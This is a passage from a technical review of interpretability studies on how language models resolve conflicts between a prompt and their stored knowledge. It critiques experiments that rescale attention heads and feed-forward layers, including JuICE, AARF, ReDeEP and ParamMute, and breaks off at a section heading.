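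The intervention also changed more than which city the model named. Prompt answers gained 60 points while memorised answers lost only 39, so about a third of the net gain came from answers that had previously named neither city. Before the intervention, 7,961 answers began by repeating "The capital of [country] is". Afterwards 57,440 did, and 92 per cent of those gave the prompt's city. Once a model has repeated those words, the obvious continuation is the word that followed them in the prompt. Reversing the head may mainly have made the model repeat the prompt's sentence, including the city. Yu and colleagues similarly suggest that the change strengthens copying, but they did not test this.

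The team found comparable heads in Pythia 2.8B and GPT-2 XL but used larger negative factors there, −2.8 and −6.8. Rescaling the heads from Pythia 1.4B did not have the same effect on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements on many subjects, such as Google having developed the Apple A5 chip. With the same α, both memorised and prompt answers became rarer and invalid answers more common. This may be because the memory head handles geography more than memory, since many of the words its weights promote most strongly are places and nationalities. However, another head, in layer 11, had a similar effect on capitals, and its weights showed no such readable pattern.

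### Recalling a fact or blocking a copy

A head can favour "Warsaw" over "London" by lowering the score of words already in the prompt, without contributing anything about Poland. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) identified two heads in GPT-2 Small that seem to work this way. Removing both cut the share of memorised answers from 4.13 to 0.65 per cent.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested what these heads suppress. They multiplied only the attention weight that each head gives to the false answer in the prompt by a factor α, which makes the head respond more strongly to that word. At α = 5, the number of correct answers rose from 412 to 5,032 out of 10,000. Scaling random heads in the same layers had little effect at factors up to 10. The team then replaced the false answer in each prompt with the true one. Amplifying the heads now reduced GPT-2's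 accuracy, to less than 90 per cent at α = 5 and less than 70 per cent at α = 10, so the heads suppress copying whether or not the copied word is true.

Many of the answers counted as recalled facts did not come from stored knowledge. In 62 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts, the correct answer is part of the subject's name, as "Apple" is in "Apple A5". With α = 10, GPT-2 answered 71 per cent of these prompts correctly, compared with 23 per cent of the others. Fewer of the Pythia 6.9B prompts contained such a hint, and on those without one, amplification raised the share of correct answers from about 30 to about 40 per cent. Blocking the copy therefore helps the models produce some stored facts, but far fewer than the overall figure for GPT-2 suggests.

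These results suggest another possible explanation for the repeated sentences at α = −0.7. Yu and colleagues' memory head may also suppress copying, in which case reversing it would make it promote copying. This remains a guess, because Campregher and colleagues studied different heads.

### Removing many heads at once

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, used α = 0 on groups of heads. They scored each head by path patching, which isolates its effect from that of other heads. To find the heads that bring in the prompt's answer, they:

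- ran the model on the original prompt and recorded every head's output;
- ran it again with a placeholder in place of the false city and recorded the outputs again;
- reran the original prompt with every head fixed at its original output except one, which received its output from the placeholder run.

The head's score is the change in the gap between the two answers. The team scored the heads that bring in the memorised answer in a similar way. They removed the highest-scoring context heads to strengthen memory's influence, and memory heads to strengthen the prompt's. They used a separate set of questions to choose how many heads to remove.

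On average across eight models, removing context heads raised the share of memorised answers from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent, and removing memory heads raised the share of prompt answers from 50.3 to 88.8 per cent. These results do not show the strong preference for copying that Yu and colleagues found, so that preference may have come from working with one head at a time. Individual models still differed. In GPT-2 XL, removing context heads raised memorised answers to 97.9 per cent, but removing memory heads raised prompt answers only from 40.8 to 68.9 per cent.

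Heads identified using capitals also worked on other relations, which Jin and colleagues take as evidence of universal memory and context heads. But the other relations were countries, continents and official languages, all related to geography, and the effect was often smaller. In GPT-2 XL, the share of memorised answers about continents rose from 41.5 to 53.1 per cent. The team acknowledges that the removed heads may have other functions and that it did not study what the model loses without them.

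### Heads that change sides

Removing a "context head" is a sensible way to strengthen memory only if the head plays that role on every prompt. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested this in Gemma with two kinds of conflict about capitals. One kind stated the false capital in a single sentence, and the other supported it with a fluent paragraph of invented evidence. The table shows how removing each of four heads changed the probability of each answer. These are the heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer in one-sentence conflicts.

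| Head removed | One sentence: prompt's answer | One sentence: memorised answer | Paragraph: prompt's answer | Paragraph: memorised answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

Two of the four heads switched between favouring the prompt and favouring memory. Li and colleagues describe them as context heads that became memory heads. The usual naming would reverse those labels, because removing these heads made the prompt's answer more likely in the one-sentence case. Four heads in one model are a small sample. Campregher and colleagues found a similar dependence on subject matter in Pythia 6.9B, where one head favoured the prompt when the answer was a location and memory when it was a language. Its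 average effect was close to zero, so a ranking over mixed questions would have missed it.

The models' overall preference for memory or prompt is just as unstable. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran Yu and colleagues' prompts on 31 models without altering any heads. When they replaced the question with a sentence to complete, beginning "Of course, the capital of", Qwen3-14B's share of memorised answers rose from 0 to 95 per cent. In Pythia 2.8B, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised prompt answers from 29 to 93 per cent, about as much as reversing the memory head did in Pythia 1.4B. The same passage lowered prompt answers in several Qwen and Ministral models. An α tuned on one template may therefore fail on another because the initial balance between memory and prompt is different.

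Specialised heads may also be rarer in larger models. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the copy-suppression analysis on Llama 3.1 8B and found that its heads were much less specialised.

### Running the model twice

Li and colleagues also found that interventions that are useful individually can cancel each other out when combined. They gave the model a paragraph supporting a false answer and ranked heads by how much removing each one raised the probability of the memorised answer. That probability was 0.03 in the intact model, 0.12 without the top-ranked head and 0.24 without the top three, but only 0.14 without the top ten. Removing an early head changes the input to later heads, which may then behave differently than they did when tested individually.

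Their method, JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), deals with this in two stages. The team first scales each head by itself on four example questions covering the different kinds of conflict, and discards any head that makes the desired answer less likely in any of them. It keeps a small number of the best heads, typically five, for positive scaling and another set for negative scaling. Then the model answers each new question as follows:

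1. It runs on the prompt without changes, and the software saves the outputs of the selected heads.
2. It runs on the same prompt again. Each selected head now computes a new output, and the software adds α times the saved output to it.

Suppose a head outputs o in the first run and o′ in the second. The method replaces o′ with o′ + α·o, so α = 0 leaves the model unchanged, whereas ordinary rescaling does so at a factor of 1. When only one head changes, o′ equals o and the result is the same as rescaling by 1 + α. The methods differ when several heads change together, because changes to earlier heads affect a later head's output. Setting the later head to zero removes its current output, while adding the saved copy with α = −1 subtracts its output from before the other changes.

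Li and colleagues show why this matters with a two-layer toy model that has one head per layer. The upper head can attend to a subject and output a stored fact about it, or attend to an earlier word and copy it. With C₁ and C₂ as its attention scores for the copied word and the subject, and C₃ and C₄ as the strengths with which it promotes the resulting answers, the model outputs the stored fact if

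exp(C₁)·C₃ < exp(C₂)·C₄

and copies otherwise. The exponentials come from the softmax that turns attention scores into weights. Copying also requires the lower head, which marks each word with the one before it. When copying dominates, both heads look like context heads. Removing the lower one stops the copying, and the upper one switches to recall. Removing the upper one as well deletes the fact. JuICE instead subtracts the upper head's old copying output and leaves the new recall in place. The team proved that training can produce such a dual-purpose head in a simplified version of this model, which makes it plausible that real models have them too.

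The next table shows the percentage of cases in which Gemma and Llama 2 gave the memorised answer, averaged over six kinds of fact, including sports, authors and company founders. "Head removal" is Jin and colleagues' method, and "One run" is JuICE without the saved outputs.

| Method | Gemma: no conflict | Gemma: sentence | Gemma: paragraph | Llama 2: no conflict | Llama 2: sentence | Llama 2: paragraph |
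|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Head removal | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| One run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 | 80.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

JuICE made both models almost as accurate with a false paragraph in the prompt as without one. It also preserved accuracy on ordinary questions, which is good evidence that it did not damage the models generally, while removing heads lowered Gemma's accuracy on those questions by 17 points. The heads were selected using only questions about capitals, so their effect on questions about authors and sports is harder to attribute to geography than Yu and colleagues' result. But in Llama 2, removing heads worked as well as JuICE on one-sentence conflicts, so the second run matters more for some prompts and models than for others.

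JuICE was less effective at making models favour the prompt than at making them favour memory. On five other datasets, it raised average accuracy from 45.0 to 66.2 per cent in Gemma and from 34.9 to 66.6 per cent in Llama 2. Those datasets include tasks such as ending a proverb in an unusual way, so these results are not directly comparable with those for favouring memory.

### Two conflicting facts from training

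Attention heads also matter when the prompt contains neither answer. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people had two biographies that gave different universities or employers. When asked where such a person had studied, the models gave the two answers roughly equal probabilities on average.

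The team then tried to switch each model to the answer it had not chosen. For each question, they selected the 30 heads with the largest direct effect on that answer and amplified them with JuICE at α = 5. This changed the answer in 84 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Zeroing the 30 heads that most supported the chosen answer changed it in 43 to 65 per cent. When the team trained the models on conflicting statements about real people and events instead, JuICE succeeded in only 48 to 78 per cent of cases.

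The high success rates are less surprising given that the team picked heads that already promoted the desired answer on the same question. A more informative test excluded heads that strongly supported both answers. This removed most of the influential heads, leaving on average only 7 to 14 of the 30 for the invented people and 5 to 11 for real subjects, yet JuICE worked as well or better with the smaller sets. Pham and colleagues also looked for heads that settle conflicts in general, by collecting those that ranked highly in at least half of the questions. Replacing these heads' outputs with ones from a model trained without the contradictions changed at most 52 per cent of answers about invented people and 29 per cent about real subjects. They conclude that a dedicated conflict circuit is unlikely, though their search was too coarse to rule one out.

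### Copying against recall

Yu and colleagues found it easier to make a model copy than recall, while Jin and colleagues could make it do either. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) studied the same choice using steering in *To Copy or Not to Copy*. They recorded the residual stream for prompts with a false answer in an irrelevant sentence, and for prompts with the false answer in a sentence that answered the question. They used the difference between the two averages as a vector to add at a chosen layer and token. Positive strengths should favour recall, and negative strengths should favour copying.

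A strength of −3 was enough to induce copying, but restoring recall took a strength of 30. These strengths are not comparable with a head's α. A change at the subject, the false answer or the last token could induce copying, but only a change at the false answer restored recall. When recall returned, perplexity rose sharply, attention to the false answer fell and attention to the subject rose.

"Easier" here refers to the strength and placement of the vector, not to the success rate. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, Gemma 2 2B recalled the right answer in up to 66 per cent of cases after steering, but copied the false one in at most 34 per cent. The instructions told the models to copy an answer from the context if it was there and otherwise use their own knowledge. Steering towards recall had to counteract that instruction as well as the false statement, which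 may explain part of the difference. These results, together with those of Jin and colleagues and of JuICE, suggest that the asymmetry depends on the prompt and the method at least as much as on the model.

### Whether attention reads and FFNs remember

A common account is that attention heads carry information from the prompt, while FFNs supply stored knowledge. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) repeats it, attributing neglect of a document to heads that fail to retain its content and FFNs that overwrite that content with stored knowledge. Sun and colleagues built their RAG experiments on the same idea, with "copying heads" drawing on the document.

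The head experiments rule out a strict version of this account, in which heads deal only with the prompt, because the heads Pham and colleagues studied supplied facts that no prompt contained. But a weaker version, in which FFNs store the facts and heads move them to the answer position, fits much of the evidence. Jin and colleagues removed whole FFNs and attention blocks from GPT-2 XL in groups of about five layers. Early FFNs mattered a great deal and late ones hardly at all. At the answer position, the middle and late attention blocks were crucial. Preventing the answer position from attending to the country's name in the false statement made the memorised capital less likely. So early FFNs might add information about Poland at the position of "Poland", and later heads might retrieve "Warsaw" from there. Rescaling a head at the answer position cannot show whether the head retrieves the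 fact this way or holds it in its own weights.

Other results don't fit the weaker version so easily. The FFN that supplied "Warsaw" in Merullo and colleagues' experiment was well past the early layers. Li and colleagues found that removing nearly any FFN or attention block from Gemma lowered the probability of the memorised answer when there was no conflict, but raised it when a paragraph supported the false answer. This could mean that FFNs also support the prompt's answer, but the memorised answer started near zero in the paragraph case, so almost any disturbance could have raised it. Farahani and colleagues saw only a slight and statistically weak increase in the FFNs' support for the memorised answer after attention had shifted to the subject. These studies removed whole blocks or changed heads or the residual stream, so they provide little evidence about what an FFN contributes when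 its own output is amplified.

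## Multiplying late feed-forward outputs by ten in retrieval-augmented generation

A language model can contradict a retrieved document even when the document is correct and relevant. Sun and colleagues argue that this happens because late FFNs add too much stored knowledge to the residual stream and because what the attention heads copy from the document is lost before it reaches the output. Their main evidence about the FFNs comes from multiplying the outputs of five of them by ten.

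The paper calls a statement a RAG hallucination if the retrieved text contradicts it or does not support it. The cause can be hard to identify, as one of the paper's examples shows. A retrieved page stated that 3D ultrasounds work best between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. Llama 2 70B recommended 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures". The paper presents this as a conflict between the document and the model's memory, but it gives the remembered answer as 24 to 32 weeks. The range the model gave was in the document, so the model may have copied it from there.

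The experiments used the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. The data came from RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which human annotators marked the hallucinations. The responses answer questions, summarise news or describe businesses from structured data.

### The Parametric Knowledge Score

To measure how much an FFN contributes at a given token, the team applied the logit lens to the stream just before and just after the FFN. This gives two provisional distributions over the next token, P and Q. The Parametric Knowledge Score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

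JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P·ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q·ln(Q/M)

Here M is the average of P and Q, and the sums run over the vocabulary. The score ranges from zero, if the FFN leaves the distribution unchanged, to ln 2 (about 0.69), if the two distributions have no token in common.

Suppose "Warsaw" and "Kraków" each have a probability of 50 per cent before the FFN. The score is 0.10 whether the FFN changes these to 90 and 10 per cent or to 10 and 90 per cent. It therefore measures how far an FFN moves the provisional prediction, but not whether the move is toward the document's answer or the remembered one. An FFN that shifts probability between "the" and "a" can score just as highly. Calling the result "parametric knowledge" also assumes that whatever an FFN adds comes from storage.

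In late layers, hallucinated responses had higher average scores than truthful ones. The team called the late FFNs whose scores correlated most strongly with hallucination "Knowledge FFNs", but this procedure does not test whether they supply facts. The correlation could also have other causes, because the team averaged the score over each whole response, and most of a hallucinated response may be accurate. For example, if business descriptions had both higher scores and more hallucinations than news summaries, scores would correlate with hallucination even if the FFNs did nothing unusual at the false words.

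The team also asked the model the questions without documents and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify those the tested model could answer from memory. The truthful responses to these questions had lower scores than the hallucinated responses. Sun and colleagues take this as support for their account, since the model seems to add less stored knowledge when it answers truthfully. The result is still strange for a measure of recall, because the score was lower where the model had the right fact to recall. Comparing truthful responses to known and unknown questions would have shown whether the score depends on knowledge at all.

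*ReDeEP* is primarily a hallucination detector, and it combines this score with an External Context Score for attention heads. To compute the context score for each head, it averages the last-layer vectors of the 10% of document tokens that received the most attention, then measures how similar that average is to the new token's last-layer vector. The table shows how well each score detected hallucinations on RAGTruth when the team computed it token by token. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen truthful one, so guessing gives 0.5.

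| Model | FFN score alone | Head score alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.733 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.721 | 0.804 | 0.818 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.610 | 0.734 | 0.752 |

The FFN score carries some information about hallucination but adds little to the head score. The best detector used 10 FFNs in Llama 2 7B and 30 of the 32 in Llama 3 8B. The latter fits poorly with the idea that a few late FFNs are responsible for hallucination, but this is weak evidence because detection accuracy changed little with the number of FFNs used.

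### The tenfold test

To test whether the FFNs cause hallucinations or only correlate with them, the team measured how rescaling affects the NLL of truthful responses. They multiplied the outputs of the five FFNs most closely related to hallucination by α = 10 and compared the NLL before and after. As a control, they amplified the nearest FFN in an adjacent layer for each of the five.

The team reports that the selected FFNs affected the NLL significantly more than the controls did, but it does not name a statistical test. A bar chart shows the averages without exact values, on an axis that extends to a rise of 4. Even a rise of 2 would make a typical token about seven times less probable, so the intervention may have changed the model's predictions drastically.

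In a parallel test, the team disrupted 32 "copying heads", which raise the score of whatever token they attend to. This tendency depends on a head's weights, so the team could rank the heads without running the model on any text. Each head has a matrix that converts an attended token into output scores, and a large share of positive eigenvalues in this matrix indicates copying. The team estimated that share from the matrix's trace, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues, and from bounds on where the eigenvalues can lie.

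The researchers then replaced the selected heads' attention scores with random draws from a standard normal distribution. After the softmax, these heads spread their attention over the text without regard to content. As a control, the researchers did the same to other heads in the same layers. Disrupting the copying heads again had the larger effect, though the plot's axis extends only to 0.4 this time.

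Randomising attention is a gentler intervention than tenfold amplification, because the head's output is still a weighted average of vectors that the model computed. However, it disrupts the head's attention to the question and to the sentence the model is writing, as well as to the document, which could raise the NLL even with no document to copy from. Changing only the attention to the document's tokens would have been a more specific test.

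### Crowding out the document or damaging the model

In Sun and colleagues' interpretation, the amplified FFNs output stored facts that compete with the document and make the truthful response less likely. But the truthful response would also become less likely if the amplified vectors contained nothing about the topic and merely disrupted prediction. The truthful responses seem to have come from the model itself, so it already assigned them high probability, and almost any large disturbance would raise their NLL. The average also gives as much weight to "the" and "of" as to the words that state a fact.

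The matched controls rule out the simplest version of this objection, that amplifying any FFN at that depth has the same effect. They do not control for the length of the FFN's vector, and a longer vector disrupts the stream more at α = 10. Matching by position is also imperfect near the top of the network. The paper doesn't list the five layers, but if they were the last five, every control would have to come from further down, where more layers remain to correct a disturbance. Some late FFNs also normally lower the score of the top-ranked word, so amplifying them would make almost any likely text less likely.

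Amplifying five FFNs causes a larger disturbance than amplifying one. In the earlier normalisation example, amplifying one FFN tenfold shrinks everything else by a factor of 2.2. Amplifying five shrinks it by a factor of 4.2 if their vectors are at right angles, and by 7.1 if they all point the same way. The actual disturbance is larger than these factors, because each amplified FFN after the first computes its output from a stream that the ones below have already distorted. The fifth FFN's input may be unlike anything it received in training.

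The paper's formula for the final logits does not show this side effect because it omits the final normalisation, which the paper does include in its formula for the logit lens. The formula multiplies the token's embedding and the output of every head and FFN by the output matrix, then adds up the results. Under this formula, amplifying the last FFN would leave every other contribution unchanged, but in the real model the normalisation shrinks all the others, including whatever the copying heads brought in from the document.

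Several further measurements would help to decide between the two explanations.

| Measurement | If stored facts crowd out the document | If the model is damaged |
|---|---|---|
| NLL of hallucinated responses to the same prompts | Falls, or rises less than for truthful responses | Rises about as much |
| NLL of unrelated text that requires no stored facts | Changes little | Also rises |
| Adding a random vector as long as the extra FFN output | Has a much smaller effect | Has a similar effect |
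| NLL of truthful responses at many values of α | Rises steadily from α = 1 | Rises mainly at large α |

The comparison with hallucinated responses would be the most informative, since a random vector is an easy control to beat. The team could have drawn these responses from RAGTruth, which contains several models' responses to the same questions. They would have needed to focus on the words that differ, because truthful and hallucinated summaries of the same article share most of their wording.

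The team ran one test in the opposite direction, removing single FFNs from Llama 2 7B and measuring "parametric knowledge bias", a metric from an earlier study of conflicts between a model's memory and real documents. Higher values mean a stronger bias toward memory.

| Questions from | Intact model | Without the last FFN | Without the 16th FFN | Without the first FFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1.44% | 0.52% | −1.61% | 1.33% |
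| SQuAD | 5.10% | 1.24% | 2.18% | 3.30% |
| Natural Questions | 4.45% | 2.55% | 2.16% | undefined |

The bias fell wherever the team could calculate it, as their account predicts. But removing the 16th FFN, which is in the middle of the network, reduced the bias more than removing the last one on two of the three datasets. Removing the first FFN left the measure undefined on Natural Questions because of a division by zero. The paper doesn't report accuracy after the removals, so the bias may have fallen partly because a weakened model produces fewer remembered answers of any kind.

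Another result in the paper suggests that hallucinations often occur without an unusually large FFN contribution. To study attention separately, the team discarded hallucinated responses with above-average Parametric Knowledge Scores. In 65.2 per cent of the remaining cases, GPT-4o judged that the passage with the most attention contained information from the truthful answer. The team suggests that other heads may have suppressed the information copied from that passage.

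### A repair that changes heads and FFNs together

Sun and colleagues also developed a repair called AARF ("Add Attention Reduce FFN"). For each new token, AARF adds up the Parametric Knowledge Scores of the selected Knowledge FFNs and subtracts the External Context Scores of the selected copying heads, using weights that the team tuned. If the result exceeds a threshold, AARF multiplies the outputs of those heads by a factor above 1 and the outputs of those FFNs by a factor below 1. Otherwise, the model continues unchanged.

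On RAGTruth, the team used α = 5 for the heads and α = 0.2 for the FFNs. On Dolly (AC), a dataset of summaries, answers and extracted information, they used 2 for the heads and 0.5 for the FFNs. At these settings, an FFN can't overwhelm the residual stream the way it can at α = 10. The paper does not state how many FFNs AARF scales down. It uses the same symbol for them as for the detector's FFNs, but that could mean 30 of the 32 FFNs in Llama 3 8B. Reducing all of those to a fifth would probably ruin the text.

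GPT-4o compared each AARF response with one from the unmodified model and decided which was more truthful.

| Dataset | Model | AARF better | Tie | Unmodified better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Llama 2 7B | 155 | 185 | 110 |
| RAGTruth | Llama 2 13B | 160 | 178 | 112 |
| RAGTruth | Llama 3 8B | 170 | 183 | 97 |
| Dolly (AC) | Llama 2 7B | 28 | 54 | 18 |
| Dolly (AC) | Llama 2 13B | 30 | 57 | 13 |
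| Dolly (AC) | Llama 3 8B | 19 | 66 | 15 |

AARF won 58 to 64 per cent of the RAGTruth comparisons that weren't ties, a margin that chance would rarely produce with this many examples. On Dolly (AC), the advantage is clear only for Llama 2 13B. Ties were the most common verdict in every row, even though GPT-4o was told that a tie was generally unnecessary.

The verdicts may be unreliable. In an earlier version of the paper, Sun and colleagues used a prompt that labelled the two systems "AARF" and "Baseline". The published prompt labels them A and B, with AARF as A, so a judge that tends to pick the first answer would favour AARF unless the team varied the order.

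Two of the three examples in the published paper also contain errors that GPT-4o missed. One asks how to boil potatoes for easy peeling, based on three passages. The AARF response recommends peeling them with a drill and a toilet brush and credits this to the third passage, but it comes from the first. The unmodified model described the third passage correctly. GPT-4o preferred the AARF response, and the paper presents it as an example of better attribution. The other example is a summary of an opinion piece about a football player's murder trial. The AARF version states that the case shows players need more thorough vetting, while the article argues that the league mostly vets them very well. The unmodified model's summary wasn't faithful either, since it added a detail about how long the jury deliberated.

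Even if AARF reduces hallucinations, the comparison doesn't show that turning down the FFNs contributed, because the team reports no version that changes only the heads or only the FFNs. Amplified copying could account for the whole improvement. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* that RAGTruth responses that copy more from the context tend to contain fewer hallucinations of this kind. Turning down the FFNs might even have made the text worse, with the amplified heads more than making up for it. Zhao, Gao and colleagues note in *Resonant Context Anchoring* that methods that suppress neurons often increase perplexity, so a version with only the FFNs reduced would also need a test on ordinary text.

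Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoDA*, provide some evidence that a repair can work without changing the FFNs. They used Sun and colleagues' two scores to find the layers where hallucinated and accurate tokens diverge, which were in the middle and later parts of the network, and changed only the attention in those layers. For each head, their method compares the vectors the head would copy from the most-attended context tokens with those it would copy from other tokens. It then increases attention to the tokens with similar vectors and reduces it for the rest.

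The paper tests *CoDA* on six sets of questions, measuring context recall, which is higher when answers match the document. Average recall was 63.4 for ordinary RAG, 68.1 for *ReDeEP*, 69.5 for *ParamMute*, which suppresses FFNs, and 72.0 for *CoDA*. The paper claims the best result on every set, but its table shows another method slightly ahead on Natural Questions and a different one slightly ahead on TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, *ReDeEP* and *ParamMute* both did slightly worse than ordinary RAG. Changing attention alone worked at least as well as suppressing FFNs, so a successful repair is weak evidence about the cause of hallucination. However, the methods differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that FFNs play no part.

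### What a high score indicates

Later papers have reused the Parametric Knowledge Score but interpret it in different ways. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) combines it with a new context score to detect hallucinations. *Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms* (2026) calculates it for the last tenth of a model's layers and treats a high value as a sign of reliance on memorised information, because late FFNs are said to hold most factual knowledge. That premise is doubtful, since Jin and colleagues found that removing late FFNs from GPT-2 XL had little effect. *LLM Microscope* (2025) predicts that a model will be more confident in an answer when the score is high, so a high score would be a good sign when the model's memory is right.

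Putting known information into the FFNs and checking whether the score rises would help show what the score measures. Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They trained a small set of extra FFN weights, called an adapter, on each passage and added the adapters to Qwen2.5-1.5B. The questions covered 300 news articles published after the model's training data ended, so the model couldn't already know most of the answers.

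| Information available to the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.2% |
| Adapters only | 9.2% |
| Passages in the prompt | 64.0% |
| Passages in the prompt and adapters | 70.3% |

The average score was higher with adapters than with the passages alone, whether or not the passages were also in the prompt. Most of the increase was in late layers. But accuracy fell by 55 points when adapters replaced the passages and rose by 6 when the model had both, so a higher score can accompany either better or much worse answers.

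The rise may not reflect the injected facts, because the adapters also made answers shorter. When asked what a singer had fractured, the model with an adapter answered "her nose", while the model with the passage in its prompt added a clause of explanation. The team averaged the score over all the tokens in an answer. Longer answers contain more words that are easy to predict, and an FFN may change the prediction very little at those words, so shorter answers could have higher averages because of their length alone. Tang and colleagues trained an adapter on general question answering for another experiment, and it would have been a useful control here.

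*FACTUM* disputes both the measurement and the claim that strong recall causes errors. It argues that the logit lens is an unreliable guide to what vectors in the middle of the network represent, and replaces the Parametric Knowledge Score with "parametric force", the length of the vector that the FFN adds. The team had two Llama models write long reports from up to 15 documents and examined the digit in each citation. A citation counted as hallucinated if the cited document did not support the sentence. In both models, correct citations had more parametric force than hallucinated ones, the opposite of what we would expect if excessive recall caused the errors. Combined in a logistic regression, *FACTUM*'s four scores detected hallucinated citations by Llama 3.1 8B with an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.536 for Sun and colleagues' two scores, which is close to guessing.

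This is a good reason not to treat strong FFN activity as a general sign of error, but it doesn't directly refute Sun and colleagues. The model can't have learned in training which of 15 newly retrieved documents supports a sentence, so a long FFN vector at the citation digit can't be the recalled answer. A wrong citation can also accompany a true statement, which is a different failure from contradicting a document. The team reduced each score to the one feature that best predicted hallucination, and the candidates included the score's slope across layers, so "more force" may not mean longer vectors overall. Their result is also only a correlation, because they did not rescale any FFN.

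In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) partly reproduced the original correlation in a smaller model from another family. They had Qwen3-0.6B answer questions about companies' financial reports, and automated judges labelled the hallucinations. Late FFNs again had higher scores in hallucinated responses, except in the final layer. Hallucinated responses also had lower context scores, as in Llama 2, but the team did not find the link between these scores and copying heads. The late-layer pattern is therefore not unique to Llama 2, although this study did not test whether the FFNs cause the errors.

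The same study also provides a reason to doubt the causal interpretation. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier on both scores from Qwen3-0.6B and used it to detect hallucinations in responses by GPT-4.1 mini, a larger OpenAI model. The classifier worked about as well as on Qwen's own responses, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 75 per cent in both cases. Because it used both scores, it is unclear how much the FFN score contributed. But Qwen only processed GPT-4.1 mini's finished responses, so its FFNs can't have caused the errors in them. Any information the FFN score provided about those errors must have come from the text itself, perhaps from how unexpected its words were given the document. The same could be true when a model's score rises on its own hallucinations.

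## Turning down or removing whole feed-forward layers

Sun and colleagues amplified the FFNs they suspected of overriding documents, whereas Huang and colleagues turned such FFNs down. Their method, ParamMute, removes the outputs of eight of the 32 FFNs in Llama 3 8B and then fine-tunes the model to answer from documents.

### Conflicts with a correct document

The head experiments mostly created conflicts by putting false statements in the prompt. Huang and colleagues wanted cases where the document is right and the model's memory is wrong, since RAG should prevent these errors. They built a test set, CoFaithfulQA, from six public question sets in which each question comes with a passage containing the answer. They kept only questions that the model answered consistently from memory, with at least three of its five answers agreeing when it had no passage. When all five differed, the model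 gave its remembered answer in only 3 per cent of cases once it had the passage.

GPT-4o and GLM-4-plus, another large language model, then compared each settled answer with the passage, and a question counted as a conflict only if both models found that the two disagreed. Human annotators checked 900 cases and agreed with the two models on 90.4 per cent of them on average. The final set has about 24,000 questions on which memory and passage agree, and between 7,300 and 8,200 on which they conflict, depending on which of the paper's two figures for Natural Questions is correct.

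The team calls an answer "unfaithful" if it conflicts with the passage and "faithful" otherwise. These labels can mislead because the model gave the answer from memory, without seeing the passage. They indicate whether the passage contradicts or confirms the model's settled memory.

### Ranking layers by their active neurons

To choose which FFNs to suppress, the team counted a neuron as active if its activation was above zero. For each layer, they calculated the share of active neurons, averaged it over the tokens of an answer, and compared the two groups:

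gap = average share for unfaithful answers − average share for faithful answers

Most layers showed little difference. Those with a clear gap typically lay 60 to 85 per cent of the way through the network, or roughly layers 19 to 27 in Llama 3 8B. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3 70B showed the same pattern. The paper reports that the share of active neurons in these layers correlated significantly with unfaithfulness, but with over 31,000 answers, even a correlation of about 0.011 would be significant under the test it used.

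Huang and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the model relies more on memory when it is unfaithful. However, the answers in both groups came from memory, so a measure of recall should be about equally high for both. The gap may instead reflect a difference between wrong and right memories, such as how much information the model has stored about the subject. Huang and colleagues don't specify whether the passage was in the prompt when they recorded the activations. If it was, the unfaithful answers contradicted the text just before them, and the extra activity could be a response to unexpected words.

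The groups also contain different questions. The trivia datasets SearchQA and TriviaQA supply 68 per cent of the faithful answers and less than a third of the unfaithful ones. This difference can't explain the whole gap, because the team also found a gap within HotpotQA alone.

The count ignores how strongly each neuron fires, which is a more basic weakness in a measure of recall. Suppose all value vectors have the same length and are at right angles to each other. Ten neurons with an activation of 0.1 raise the count more than one neuron with an activation of 5, but the single neuron adds a vector about 16 times as long as the ten add together. Like the length of an FFN's output, the count doesn't distinguish grammar from facts.

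Negative activations are another problem. In Llama models, a neuron's activation is the product of two factors, as Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, write out:

m_i = f(x·g_i) × (x·k_i)

Here g_i is a second learned vector, called the gate. The product can be large and negative. The neuron then subtracts a multiple of its value vector and may strongly affect the output, but a count of positive activations would treat it as inactive. The formula in ParamMute has only one factor, so it is unclear whether the count used the gate or the product.

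These objections concern how the team chose the layers. The eight FFNs could still support remembered answers, and turning them down tests this separately.

### The curve over α

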